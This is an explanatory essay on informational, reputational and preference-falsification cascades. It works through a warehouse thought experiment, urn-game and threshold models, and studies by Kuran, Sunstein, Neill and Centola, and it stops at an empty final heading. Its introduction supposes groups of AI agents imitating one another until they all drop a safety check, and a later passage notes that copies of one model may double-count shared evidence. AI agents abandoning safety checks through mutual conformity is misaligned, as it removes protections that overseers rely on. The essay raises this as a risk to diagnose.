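# Informational, reputational and preference-falsification cascades: how they differ and which could occur among AI agents

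## Three reasons to do what others do

In the social sciences, a cascade is a run of choices in which each agent's choice makes the next agent more likely to choose the same way. Scholars have used the idea to explain scares over chemical waste and revolutions that surprised even their leaders. Three mechanisms can produce such a run. In an informational cascade, agents follow earlier choices because they treat them as evidence about a fact. In a reputational cascade, agents go along with the apparent majority because they would be worse off if they stood apart. In a preference-falsification cascade, agents reveal a preference they had been hiding, which makes it safer for the next agent to do the same.

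AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks on their own, often work in groups where each can see what the others did. Many of them might change their behaviour together, for instance by all dropping a safety check they had been keeping. How to reverse the change depends on why they changed. Fresh evidence can correct agents that misread one another, but it does little for agents that knew the facts all along and conformed to avoid a penalty.

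### One meeting, told three ways

Suppose a company plans to move its warehouse to a cheaper site, and the manager asks ten staff in turn to approve the plan. Each hears all the earlier answers, and all ten approve.

In one version of the meeting, nobody would resent an objection. The staff want to know whether the move will save money, and each has looked into one part of the question. Rosa, who answers third, has heard from a haulier that the access road floods. This is her private signal, meaning evidence that only she has. But two colleagues have already signed, and she reasons that each of them probably had good news. If all the evidence is about equally reliable, two good pieces outweigh one bad one, so she signs. The fourth person learns nothing from her signature, because she would have signed whatever the haulier had told her. He and everyone after him are therefore in the same position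 as Rosa, and they sign whatever their own evidence. All ten staff could sign even if eight of them had bad news and only two had good.

In *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues define an informational cascade as a situation in which an agent does best to follow earlier choices whatever its own signal. They stress that people can converge in this way even when nobody punishes those who deviate. For example, some patients refuse good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them. Agreement alone is only a herd, meaning a run of agents who make the same choice for whatever reason. If the ten staff had read out their evidence before anyone voted, they would probably still have agreed, but on staying put.

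In a different version of the meeting, everyone has read the haulier's report, and most of the staff think the move is a mistake. But the manager likes the plan, and the last person to oppose one of his favourites lost her place on the good projects. A sanction is any penalty like this that others impose on someone for what she openly says or does, even one as mild as a raised eyebrow. The first two people sign. Rosa believes the plan will fail but signs too, so the fourth person sees three apparent supporters instead of two. The signatures hide disagreement with the plan rather than evidence about the warehouse, which everyone already has.

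In the last version, set a year later, the staff have signed off every stage of the move so far. Most of them never wanted it, because the new site doubles their journey to work, and they would feel the same even if the savings turned out to be real. Each has kept this quiet and assumed the others' signatures were sincere. Then one who is about to retire refuses to sign. A colleague who would never have gone first refuses too, the next few find it easier still, and by the end of the round hardly anyone will sign. The staff had been hiding a preference, and the refusals taught them nothing new about the warehouse, only that anyone else who refused would not be alone.

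*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), which presents a theory of unexpected revolutions, distinguishes a person's private preference, which she would express in a secret ballot, from her public preference, which she conveys to others. Preference falsification is openly expressing a preference other than one's own because of perceived pressure. Kuran assumed that people who do this lose some integrity, and that they weigh this loss against what they gain in reputation. In *Preference Falsification*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2025) gives an example from his own nomination to a post under President Obama. A Republican senator told Sunstein that he would be great for the job, and that of course the senator would be voting against him.

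### Thresholds, stable states and hysteresis

A single refusal set off the rest of the warehouse staff, but at another table it might have had no effect. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) explained such differences by people's thresholds, meaning the share of others who must act before a given person will. His example is a crowd of 100 in a square. One person will riot unprompted, one will riot once one other person has, one needs two others, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, and the others join in one by one until the whole crowd is rioting. If the person who needs one other is replaced by someone who needs two, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins in. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would attribute the full riot to a crowd of radicals and the broken window to one troublemaker among solid citizens,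 though the two crowds are almost identical.

An agent's threshold doesn't show why it follows others. Granovetter's list of applications includes workers who fear being among the few on strike and people who need to hear a rumour from several others before they believe it and pass it on. The same arithmetic describes both groups, although the workers respond to risk and the rumour-spreaders to evidence. An observer who has watched agents drift toward a majority, and has even measured how many others each one needed to see, has therefore shown that they follow the majority but not why.

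Thresholds also explain why a group's behaviour can stay the same for years, then change and not change back. Suppose all ten of the warehouse staff would like to refuse. Three of them would do so once two others had, two need three others, two need four, two need five and one needs six. If everybody is signing and one person refuses in a fit of temper, no one joins her, and at the next meeting she signs again. Universal signing is a stable state, meaning a level of participation that nobody has a reason to leave and that the group returns to after a small disturbance.

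Then the manager goes on leave and a milder deputy takes over. Two of the three boldest people are now willing to refuse even if no one else does. The third joins them, which is enough for the two who were waiting for three refusals, and soon all ten refuse. When the manager comes back and restores the old penalties, every threshold returns to its old value. But each person now sees nine others refusing, which is more than anyone needs, so they all keep refusing. This dependence on history, in which a shift persists after its cause is reversed, is called hysteresis. Kuran's model also allows for two stable outcomes. In one of his cases, a society can settle at no open opposition or at 80 percent, and if expected opposition surges but stays below half, it falls back to zero.

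### From two influences to two cascades

Psychologists distinguished between learning from others and giving way to them before there were any theories of cascades. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard complained that their colleagues had lumped all social effects together as "group" influence. They defined informational influence as accepting what another person conveys as evidence about reality, and normative influence as conforming to another's positive expectations, meaning those that produce good feeling when met. A person who revises her guess about a line's length after reading a trusted measuring instrument is responding to information, because she can't win an instrument's approval. Among people, too, either influence can occur without the other. Someone may say what she disbelieves in order to fit in, or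 believe an opponent she doesn't want to please. According to the textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally leads to private acceptance, a real change of opinion.

Deutsch and Gerard tested the difference with a task devised by the psychologist Solomon Asch. A subject matches the lengths of lines after several confederates of the experimenter have all given the same plainly wrong answer. Subjects who answered face to face made an average of 7.08 errors by agreeing with the confederates, compared with 5.92 for subjects who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. Hiding people from one another thus reduced conformity but didn't end it, and Deutsch and Gerard took the remaining conformity as a sign that subjects treated the others' answers as information. That interpretation is plausible but uncertain, because a flaw in the procedure left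 many subjects unaware that their answers were anonymous.

Other subjects also sat behind partitions, but the groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. These subjects' errors rose to an average of 12.47, even though every error counted against their group, and seven of the fifteen spoke of an obligation to the other members. Normative influence evidently involves more than fear of a sanction.

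All this concerned one person at one moment. In a cascade, each person who gives way influences the next. In 1992 the economists Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models of informational cascades, in which agents choose in sequence. Kuran had already worked out how social pressure could spread through a population. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) described both processes, as informational and reputational cascades. In their account, people in an informational cascade look to what most others believe because they want the truth, while people in a reputational cascade are concerned with what others will think of them.

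Their argument relies heavily on Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around an old chemical dump. In the late 1970s, alarm among residents grew into a national scare, which Kuran and Sunstein considered out of proportion to the risk. In one of their illustrations, two people call the place dangerous. A man who doubts it agrees anyway, so that nobody will think him stupid or callous. A woman who arrives later does not know that he is pretending, and becomes alarmed because everyone else seems to be. She is responding to evidence, but part of that evidence is the agreement he gave under social pressure. Kuran and Sunstein thought such mixtures were the norm and purely informational cascades the exception, because social pressure is rarely negligible.

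They also say that both kinds of cascade require people to differ in how readily they respond. If everyone interpreted the news and the threats identically and cared about them equally, they would all switch at the same moment, which would be a sudden collective shift rather than a cascade.

Kuran and Sunstein define an informational cascade more loosely than economists do. They require only that people come to believe a claim because others seem to believe it, with each new believer strengthening the case for the next. In the economists' stricter sense, a cascade starts only when an agent does best to ignore its own signal, and from then on its choices add nothing to what others know. The stricter definition is more useful for judging evidence, because many people rely on others' opinions without discarding their own. Informational and reputational cascades also don't cover every kind of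 self-reinforcing behavior. Kuran and Sunstein mention e-mail, which becomes more useful to each person as more people use it, so newcomers can have reason to adopt it without inferring anything from others' choices or fearing for their reputations.

### One pressure, two directions

The same pressure lies behind reputational cascades and preference-falsification cascades. A reputational cascade builds a false consensus, as when Rosa signs against her judgment and the table becomes unanimous even though most people at it disagree. At the meeting a year later, that consensus collapses in a preference-falsification cascade. The terms are confusing because people falsify their preferences while the consensus is building, but the cascade named after preference falsification happens when they stop.

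People under this pressure can misstate what they believe or what they want. Kuran and Sunstein call misstating a belief "knowledge falsification". People often do both at once. For example, an official at Love Canal might endorse alarming reports he knows are suspect and also pretend to support a plan to relocate residents, which he thinks is ludicrous. The distinction still matters because someone who hides a belief may change her mind when the facts change, whereas the warehouse staff would dislike the longer journey whatever the accounts showed.

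The social pressure can also reverse partway through. Sunstein compares the end of pretence to a traffic light, which turns from red to yellow as people see that others think as they do, and from yellow to green when speaking out is no longer punished or is even rewarded. Once it is rewarded, people have a reason to claim views they never held. As the Shah of Iran began to look likely to lose in 1978, many of his supporters joined the camp of Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution. Kuran expected those who privately favoured the Shah most strongly to hold out longest, because switching would compromise their integrity the most. So late in a collapse, some people who seem to be revealing their true views are hiding them, and a reputational cascade is running the other way. For example, the last warehouse staff to refuse may have liked the new site all along.

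## Informational cascades in theory

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives a mathematical model of the reasoning that led Rosa to sign at the first warehouse meeting. The model assumes only that agents want the right answer, choose one after another, and can see what earlier agents chose but not what evidence they had.

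*How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) describes a classroom version. An urn holds three balls and is equally likely to contain two blue and one yellow or two yellow and one blue. One at a time, students draw a ball, look at it privately, put it back, and announce which colour they think is in the majority. Everyone hears the earlier guesses.

Economists call the urn's majority colour the state and the ball a student draws the private signal. The signal's precision, p, is the probability that it matches the state, here 2/3. By Bayes' rule, the student's new odds are the old odds times the ratio of the chances of seeing that ball in each state. A blue ball has probability 2/3 if the urn is mostly blue and 1/3 if it is mostly yellow, so it doubles the odds on blue, while a yellow ball halves them. For any precision, a blue ball multiplies the odds on blue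 by p/(1 − p) and a yellow ball divides them by the same factor. Since blue and yellow draws cancel exactly, a student who knew of several draws would need only the difference between the two counts to update the odds.

The first student has only her own ball to go on, so she guesses its colour. The second student can infer from this what she drew. If his ball matches hers, he makes the same guess. If it doesn't, the odds are even, and the model needs a rule for ties. Suppose that in a tie, students guess the colour of their own ball. Then the second student's guess also reveals what he drew.

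Suppose the first two students both announced blue. The third knows of two blue balls, which put the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of blue. Even if she draws yellow, the odds are still 2 to 1, so she says blue whatever she has drawn. Like Rosa, she is in an informational cascade, and so is everyone after her. If the first two had disagreed, the third would have decided as though nobody had spoken.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) reached a similar result with a different set-up. Its agents look for the one option that pays among a continuous range, and once two of them have chosen the same option, the rest mostly follow.

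### How often a cascade is wrong

To find the chance that a cascade is right, take the students in pairs. Both draws match the urn with probability p², both mislead with probability (1 − p)², and otherwise they differ. A pair that differs leaves the next pair exactly where it began, so it delays the cascade but has no effect on its direction. What matters is the share of agreeing pairs that agree on the truth:

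p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

For the urn, this is 4/9 divided by 5/9, or 0.8. One class in five ends up unanimously wrong, and increasing the class size does not reduce that share. With signals of precision 0.55, the formula gives 0.3025 divided by 0.505, or about 0.6. These agents gain little from watching one another, since they would have been right 55 percent of the time alone and are now right about 60 percent of the time. If a thousand of them had shown each other their signals and gone with the majority, they would have been right about 99.9 percent of the time.

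Cascades also start early. At p = 2/3, a pair of draws agrees five times in nine, so on average fewer than four students use their own draw before the copying begins. Even if signals are barely better than a coin toss, a group of twenty has less than a 0.1 percent chance of avoiding a cascade.

These figures depend somewhat on the rule for ties. In the 1992 model, agents who face even odds toss a coin. The second agent therefore sometimes repeats the first one's choice against his own signal, and later agents cannot tell when he has done so. Under that rule, cascades start sooner and are right less often. The probability that a cascade is right becomes p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)), which is about 0.71 for p = 2/3.

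Which way a group goes can depend entirely on who speaks first. Suppose four students draw two blue balls and two yellow ones. The whole class will say blue if the blue balls come first and yellow if the yellow ones do, although the evidence is the same. In Banerjee's more extreme example, a hundred diners choose between two restaurants, A and B, and general opinion favours A by 51 to 49. Ninety-nine diners have private signals favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second diner's signal cancels hers, so he follows general opinion and also chooses A, as do the other ninety-eight.

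If the second diner had followed his own signal, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after her. He made the best choice he could for himself, but it kept the others from learning what he knew. Banerjee called this a herd externality, and pointed out that people who did not yet know their places in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

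### A thousand followers, two signals

In this model, even a long queue outside restaurant A is hardly any evidence that A is better. This is easy to see with logarithms, which turn the multiplication of odds into addition. Log-odds of zero mean that the two states are equally likely. Each signal moves the log-odds up or down by ln(p/(1 − p)), which for the urn is ln 2, or about 0.69.

| What everyone has seen | Log-odds on blue | Log-odds for a student who then draws yellow |
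|---|---|---|
| No guesses | 0 | −0.69 |
| One guess of blue | 0.69 | 0 |
| Two guesses of blue | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| A thousand guesses of blue | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| A thousand guesses of blue, then one yellow ball in public | 0.69 | 0 |

A student ignores her own ball when the last column is above zero. The third guess and the 997 after it add no information, because those students would have said blue whatever they drew. Now the experimenter draws a yellow ball and shows it to everyone. The next student says blue if she draws blue. If she draws yellow, the odds are even and she goes with her own ball. Her guess depends on her draw again, so one public ball, no more informative than each student's own, has ended the cascade after a thousand guesses.

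Ending a cascade does not always reverse it, because blue still leads by one ball and one more blue draw will restore the cascade. Suppose the urn is mostly yellow. The lead then behaves like a random walk that moves toward yellow with probability 2/3 and toward blue with probability 1/3, starting one step from a blue cascade and three steps from a yellow one. It reaches a yellow cascade first 53 percent of the time. If the urn is mostly blue, so that the class was right and the public ball was misleading, the same calculation gives about a 7 percent chance that the class goes wrong. Overall, one public ball raises the chance that the class ends up right from 80 percent to about 85 percent.

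Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how repeated public news affects a sequence of a thousand agents whose private signals are each right 75 percent of the time. The correct cascade was under way at the end in 81 percent of cases without public news, 86 percent with an average of one release, and 98 percent with an average of ten. Under their coin-toss rule, news weaker than one agent's private evidence can break a cascade, because the second agent may have chosen by coin toss. If private signals are right two-thirds of the time, a public signal that is right just over 56 percent of the time can break a cascade.

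Many social systems can shift suddenly after a small change if they happen to be near a tipping point, as Granovetter's crowd was. Informational cascades are unusual because they bring a group to that point by themselves. Agents stop contributing evidence once the public evidence for one option is strong enough to outweigh a single private signal, so the evidence never grows much stronger than that. In a later survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues extend this result to any signals of limited strength. They find that, under fairly general conditions, a group learns less from its members' choices than it would from two of the strongest signals any one member could have received. Conformity enforced by sanctions should instead grow firmer as more people join.

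Cascades are fragile only if agents understand that most of the crowd is just following others. If a student mistook a thousand guesses for a thousand independent draws, she would put the log-odds at 693 instead of 1.39, and seeing another ball would not change her mind. According to the survey, people do make this kind of mistake, so experiments are needed to find out how fragile real cascades are.

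### Other ways to end a cascade

The 1992 paper offers hybrid corn as a possible example of public news ending a cascade. Iowa farmers interviewed about the years 1928 to 1941 had known of the new seed for an average of nine years before they planted it. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a cascade of rejection lasted until better information about the seed arrived. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but caution or the price of seed could also account for it.

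A cascade can also end when a better-informed agent arrives. A newcomer to the urn class during a blue cascade faces odds of 4 to 1 in favour of blue, so she will dissent only if her evidence is right more than 80 percent of the time. Suppose it is right 90 percent of the time, and the others know this. When she says yellow, the odds become 9 to 4 in favour of yellow. A single blue ball can't outweigh that, so everyone after her says yellow. Even if the others don't know how good her evidence is, they can infer that it is probably strong because she was willing to contradict them all.

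The same expertise does harm when the expert chooses first. If the first student's evidence is right 70 percent of the time and everyone else's 67 percent, everyone from the second student on does best to copy her, so the class is right 70 percent of the time instead of 80. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and some courts still do. When people can choose when to act, the best informed tend to go first because they have the least to gain from waiting.

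Agents may also see how earlier choices turned out. In a village in New Mexico, the share of growers who planted a hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947 because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3 percent because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse.

However, agents can see results only for options that somebody has tried. The survey describes a choice between one action that pays either 1 or −1 and another that pays either 2 or −2. If the first is known to pay 1 and early opinion of the second is poor, agents may keep choosing the first and never find out that the second pays 2. More accurate reviews can even make a wrong cascade more likely, because a convincing report on one option discourages agents from exploring the other.

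A cascade can also end when the underlying fact changes, or when agents merely suspect that it has. In an example from the 1992 paper, each private signal is correct with probability 0.9, and after the hundredth agent there is a 10 percent chance that the state is drawn again. A new draw matches the old state half the time, so the right choice changes with probability 5 percent. A cascade under the coin-toss rule leaves agents about 94 percent sure that they are right. The possible change lowers this to just under 90 percent, which a contrary private signal is strong enough to outweigh. Agents go back to using their own evidence, and some of them are misled. As a result, the group switches with a probability of more than 9.35 percent, nearly twice the probability that the right choice has changed. Bikhchandani and colleagues proposed this as an explanation of fads.

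Finally, a group can contain agents who ignore the crowd. Peres and colleagues added students who always announce their own ball, and the other students don't know which ones they are. Two-thirds of these students contradict the crowd in a wrong cascade, compared with one-third in a right cascade, so later students can eventually tell which kind they are in by counting how many dissent. But the stubborn students are wrong a third of the time, so they need to become rarer as evidence accumulates.

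Peres and colleagues proved that the best policy is for the student in position t to be stubborn with a probability proportional to 1/t. For the urn, their formula gives a probability of about 35/t, so roughly the first 35 students all reveal their draws, and the thousandth has a 3.5 percent chance of doing so. The chance of a wrong guess then falls toward zero in proportion to 1/t, whereas in the original model it stays at 20 percent.

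### When groups learn anyway

All of this assumes that agents see their predecessors' choices but not their private signals. If students could see every ball, they would guess as before until the point where a cascade would have started. After that, each new ball would still affect later guesses, and a long enough run of yellow would reverse a blue majority. Partial disclosure is less reliable. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that wrong cascades can form and last even when agents see some of their predecessors' signals, as they can when everyone's private evidence is a little better.

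Choices can also reveal more information when there are more options to choose from. Suppose the students announce a probability instead of a colour and are rewarded for accuracy. The first student draws a blue ball and says 67 percent. The second says 80 percent if he draws blue and 50 percent if he draws yellow. After two blue balls, a third student who draws yellow says 67 percent, whereas in the original game she would have said "blue" like everyone else. Each announcement reveals the student's draw, so the class learns as much as it would from seeing the balls.

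A wide range of choices may not prevent a cascade if it excludes extreme values. If the students cannot announce anything above 75 percent, a cascade starts once blue leads by three balls, because the next student will say 75 percent whatever she draws. When the set of choices is finite, a cascade always starts eventually, though it may take a long time to form, in which case it is more likely to be right. Banerjee's agents herd despite having a continuous range of choices, because they get no reward for a near miss and so have no reason to adjust their choices toward their private beliefs. In *On the Robustness of Herds*, Chari and Kehoe (2002) defended the theory against the objection that investors can vary the size of their investments, arguing that herds return once investors can also decide when to invest.

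Some agents may receive much stronger private signals than others, and the outcome also depends on whether there is a limit to how strong a signal can be. Signals are bounded if no private signal can take an agent from even odds to a belief beyond some fixed level short of certainty. A ball from the urn is a bounded signal because it never takes anyone from even odds past 2/3. Signals are unbounded if, for any strength short of certainty, an agent has some chance of receiving evidence at least that strong. Smith and Sørensen (2000) analysed both cases in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* for agents who choose between two actions. With two possible states and a common goal, the group is sure to settle on the right choice eventually if signals are unbounded, but it can settle on the wrong one if they are bounded.

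When private signals are unbounded, a wrong herd eventually breaks because someone receives evidence strong enough to outweigh it, and her dissent greatly changes what later agents believe. Lecture notes on *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* contain an example in which an agent's signal can justify any belief between 0 and 1. Suppose earlier choices have put the odds at 99 to 1 that the crowd is right, and the next agent goes against it. Such a dissent occurs once in 10,000 times if the crowd is right and about once in 50 if it is wrong, so it moves the odds to about 2 to 1 against the crowd.

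When signals are bounded but come in fine gradations, a cascade in the strict sense may never begin. The shared belief approaches the point where agents would ignore their own evidence but never reaches it, and the next agent always has a small, shrinking chance of dissenting. Economists call this a limit cascade. The group still ends up in a herd, so even a thousand identical choices don't show that the agents ignored their own evidence. The herd can also be wrong. In another example from the notes, where signals can move an agent's belief no lower than 2/5 and no higher than 2/3, groups end up right 62.5 percent of the time if the stakes on both sides are equal.

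This distinction is hard to apply to real groups because no data could show whether overwhelming evidence is extremely rare or never occurs. The two cases also differ mainly in long runs of identical choices. In an example from *A Practical Approach to Social Learning* (2020), a contrary choice is still fairly likely after eight identical ones if signals are unbounded. Even when learning is certain to succeed, it can be very slow. If strong signals are rare enough, the expected wait for the last mistake is infinite. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* shows that with more than two states, the agents' preferences matter as well as their signals.

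### A common goal and separate evidence

Rosa could treat her colleagues' signatures as evidence only because they wanted the same thing from the move as she did. The lecture notes illustrate what happens when people want different things, using drivers in Texas, 70 percent of them bound for Houston and 30 percent for Dallas. Nobody is sure which city the high road leads to and which the low road. A driver might learn this from the traffic, since the busier road should be the one to Houston. But opinion can reach a point where the same share of drivers would take the high road whether it led to Houston or Dallas. From then on, the traffic carries no information, and drivers rely on their private signals. Smith and Sørensen call this confounded learning.

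The agents must also have private evidence, unlike the staff at the second warehouse meeting, and that evidence must be conditionally independent, meaning that, given the true state, one agent's error doesn't make another's more likely. The log-odds in the table can be added only under this condition. If the first two students had looked at the same ball, their matching guesses would together add 0.69 to the log-odds rather than 1.39, and a third student who drew a yellow ball would have no reason to ignore it. Copies of one language model that read the same documents may be in nearly the same position as those first two students. An agent that overlooked the overlap would count the shared evidence twice and follow the first two anyway.

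## Reputational cascades in theory

At the second warehouse meeting, Rosa signed because refusing would have cost her more than signing did. In Kuran's account of public preferences, an option can benefit the person who chooses it in three ways, which Neill (2005) summarises in *Cascade Effects in Heterogeneous Populations*. Intrinsic utility comes from the option's effect on what the group decides, and expressive utility from showing what one really wants. Reputational utility is the approval that others give in response, minus their disapproval. Kuran and Sunstein compare the approval to a subsidy and the disapproval to a tax. In a large group, one person rarely changes the decision, so the choice comes down to expression against reputation. Someone who dislikes the majority's option will go along with it if

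r × m > c

Here c is how much worse off she is for misrepresenting her view. The margin, m, is the share of people who seem to favour the option minus the share who seem to oppose it. The weight, r, is how much better off she would be agreeing with everyone than disagreeing with everyone. If r is twice c, she goes along once the option seems to lead by more than 75% to 25%.

Each person who goes along adds to the pressure on the next. Suppose the warehouse group consists of the manager and ten staff, and r is 11 units for all of them, so that each visible supporter adds one unit of pressure and each visible opponent removes one. The staff all dislike the plan, and their reluctance to sign rises in steps of one unit, from 0.5 for the mildest opponent to 9.5 for the fiercest. If they decide in that order, the manager's support is enough to make the first person sign. The second then faces two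 units of pressure against a reluctance of 1.5 and signs too, and the pressure continues to exceed each person's reluctance until all ten have signed. If the fiercest opponent goes first, she refuses. Her refusal cancels out the manager's support, which leaves no net pressure on the others, so nobody signs.

Real supporters of a view don't all exert the same pressure. Kuran and Sunstein point out that rich or senior people can reward and punish more, and that five people who insist on something may exert more pressure than fifty who mildly prefer it. Some people go along just to avoid having to explain themselves. Others shade their views before any pressure exists, in case it appears later, which Kuran and Sunstein call reputational insurance.

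### What others infer from an objection

In *A Theory of Conformity* (Bernheim, 1994), a person's status depends on what others infer about her predispositions from her actions. If status is important enough to people, many conform to one rigid standard despite their different tastes, but nobody conforms if it is relatively unimportant.

A simplified version in *Conformity Concerns* (Orzach, 2025) shows how conformity can set in abruptly. Suppose each member of staff privately objects to the plan with some strength v, measured from the group's average, and voices an objection of strength a. She loses (a − v)² for misrepresenting herself. She also loses κb², where b is the strength of objection that others attribute to her and κ is how much she minds seeming unusual. Her listeners know that people tone down their objections, so they multiply what they hear by some factor α. Her best choice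 is then to voice v/(1 + κα²), and the listeners' guesses are correct only if

α = 1 + κα²

If κ is 0.2, α is about 1.38, and everyone voices about 72 percent of what they feel. If κ is 0.25, α is 2, and they voice half. Above 0.25 the equation has no solution, and everyone ends up saying the same thing. This happens because the more people tone down their objections, the more their listeners read into a slight one, which gives people a reason to tone theirs down further. Everyone could also end up saying the same thing at lower values of κ, but Orzach assumes that in that range people settle on the more candid arrangement because it serves them better.

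In Orzach's full model, people also have private evidence about a fact, and they hide that too if they care enough about conformity. Rosa might keep quiet about a flooded road because her colleagues would attribute her objection to her longer journey to work. The group then stops learning both about the road and about what its members want. News about what other people want can break this kind of uniformity, but news about the fact cannot. Orzach cites an experiment by Schroeder and Prentice, in which undergraduates who learned what their classmates really thought about alcohol drank roughly 40 percent less than those who received information about health risks. The result fits the model, though the health information may have had little effect just because students had heard it before.

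### Strong and weak cascades

Neill asks how far a cascade spreads when people differ in how much they care about matching the majority. In his main example, 75 percent of people prefer Coke to Pepsi. They choose one at a time, after seeing what earlier people chose, and each wants a drink that is both enjoyable to them and popular.

In what Neill calls a strong cascade, people weigh their own preference against the number of others who have chosen differently. That number eventually outweighs any preference, so everyone joins. *The Great Illusion* (Bicchieri and Fukui, 1999) models a strong cascade in which everyone wants to do what the majority prefers, however small the majority. Each person counts her own preference as one vote and adds it to the votes she has seen. This is formally the same as the urn game, with a preference in place of a ball. If people toss a coin when the votes are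 tied, the whole population ends up drinking Pepsi 19 percent of the time. The 1992 model of informational cascades gives the same chance of a wrong cascade when private signals are right 75 percent of the time.

The two games produce the same sequences of choices, but the students want to know what is in the urn, while the drinkers want to know what other people like. A trustworthy opinion poll could do for the drinkers what the public yellow ball did for the students. At the warehouse, an anonymous vote would do the same, but another report on the access road would not help.

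In a weak cascade, people weigh their preference against the share of the population on each side, and some hold out even against a large majority. In Neill's simplest version, some people follow any majority and the rest ignore it.

| Share who follow any majority | Chance that Pepsi ends up ahead | Share drinking Pepsi if it does | Share drinking Coke if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22–23% | 85% | 95% |
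| 40% | 7% | 55% | 85% |
| 20% | 0% | – | 80% |

In the middle row, a Pepsi majority consists of the 25 percent who like Pepsi and another 30 percent who prefer Coke but follow the crowd. The other 45 percent keep drinking Coke, so the cascade stops partway. Pepsi can keep a lead only if more than a third of people are followers, because otherwise at least half the population drinks Coke whatever the others do.

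Beliefs about what is popular can start a cascade even if people's preferences stay the same. With 40 percent followers, the chance of a Pepsi majority rises from 7 to 21 percent if everyone wrongly assumes at the start that Pepsi is the favourite. If only the first person to choose believes this, the chance is 14 percent. The minority also benefits when its members are less likely to follow others. If only 10 percent of those who prefer Pepsi are followers, compared with 50 percent of those who prefer Coke, the chance of a Pepsi majority is 16 percent.

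Neill's drinkers naively treat every choice as a sincere sign of preference, although many of the people they watch are following others. Drinkers who allowed for this would find a Pepsi majority less convincing.

### Norms that hardly anyone wants

Bicchieri and Fukui wanted to explain why people keep following norms that most of them dislike, such as bribing officials, taking revenge, and discriminating against women and black people. If nobody knows what the others want, a few early actions can mislead everyone who acts later. Most members of a group may then privately reject a norm but think that most others accept it, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. In *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (2026), Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand use a model of such misperceptions to explain why people often underestimate support for women's rights or action on climate change,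 and why opinion shifts faster in some societies than in others.

An unpopular practice can persist even when everyone knows it is unpopular. Two firms that bribe officials may each know that the other would like to stop, and still carry on because the first to stop would lose its contracts. However, *'Everybody's doing it'* (Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy, 2025) reports an experiment in which bad norms persisted mainly when people were uncertain what others preferred.

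The warehouse staff who signed against their will added to the pressure on everyone after them, but it isn't obvious why they would hold a refusal against anyone. Perhaps they wouldn't, and their colleagues only imagine that they would. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, distinguish such imaginary pressure from real pressure and note that a single open violation can end the imaginary kind, as the child's laughter does in Andersen's story of the emperor's new clothes.

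Centola and colleagues' own model concerns the more durable case, in which people really do punish others for breaking a norm they themselves dislike. Committed believers despise those who comply only to fit in, so people who are pretending worry about being exposed. Criticising someone else is an easy way to look sincere. The model's term for this is false enforcement.

They simulated 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few true believers always follow the norm, and they put pressure on their neighbours when they see too many breaking it. The rest dislike the norm, with convictions ranging from 0 to 0.38. The pressure on an agent is the share of its neighbours who enforce the norm minus the share who enforce the opposite. An unwilling agent complies once this pressure exceeds its conviction. Enforcing takes more effort than complying, so the agent starts to enforce the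 norm only when the pressure exceeds its conviction by a further 0.125, equivalent to one more neighbour. Three enforcers among eight neighbours produce a pressure of 0.375, which is enough to turn about two-thirds of the unwilling agents into enforcers. These new enforcers then put pressure on their own neighbours, and eventually the unwilling agents do all the enforcing and the believers can stop.

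Five believers could start a cascade if they were next to one another, but not if they were scattered. When every agent could see every other, believers had little effect until they made up about a third of the population, because everybody could tell how rare they were. Random links to distant parts of the grid also showed agents more of the general opinion, so cascades weakened when more than about 1 percent of links were random and disappeared above 10 percent. Adding an equal number of equally stubborn opponents of the norm did not stop the cascade.

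Universal enforcement of a norm is stable even if nobody believes in the norm and everyone can see everyone else, although such a group would not reach that state by itself if nobody enforced the norm at the start. In one simulation, enforcement ended because agents who had enforced the norm for long enough came to believe in it. They no longer had anything to hide, so they stopped criticising others. This reduced the pressure on the remaining doubters, and eventually two-thirds of the population openly broke the norm.

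The simulation shows that false enforcement could sustain an unpopular norm, but not that it often does. The result depends on the assumption that punishing others makes a person look sincere. Centola and colleagues knew of no study that clearly favoured their mechanism over the alternatives.

### Copying to look competent

Economists also use "reputational" for a kind of herding in which nobody resents or punishes dissent itself. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), Scharfstein and Stein describe managers who ignore their own information and copy one another's investments because they worry about what future employers will think of their ability.

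The argument assumes, as Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains in her lecture *Reputational Herding*, that able managers all see parts of the same truth while poor ones see unrelated noise. Two able managers are therefore especially likely to agree. Suppose half of all managers are able, two able ones always see the same thing, and any other pair agrees half the time. An employer who thinks both managers are following their own evidence should put the chance that the second is able at 60 percent if she agrees with the first and 33 percent if she doesn't. The second manager therefore has a reason to copy the first whatever her own evidence suggests, and the two share the blame if the investment fails.

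Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers can herd in this model even if able managers' signals are not especially correlated. Once the first manager's choice has made a project look good, a second manager with contrary evidence looks more likely to be mistaken, so she may prefer to hide that evidence.

Unlike the warehouse staff, these managers should respond to public evidence. If a convincing report shows that the investment is bad, a manager can drop it without looking foolish. Rosa's colleagues signed even though they had a convincing report.

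### When evidence and approval reinforce each other

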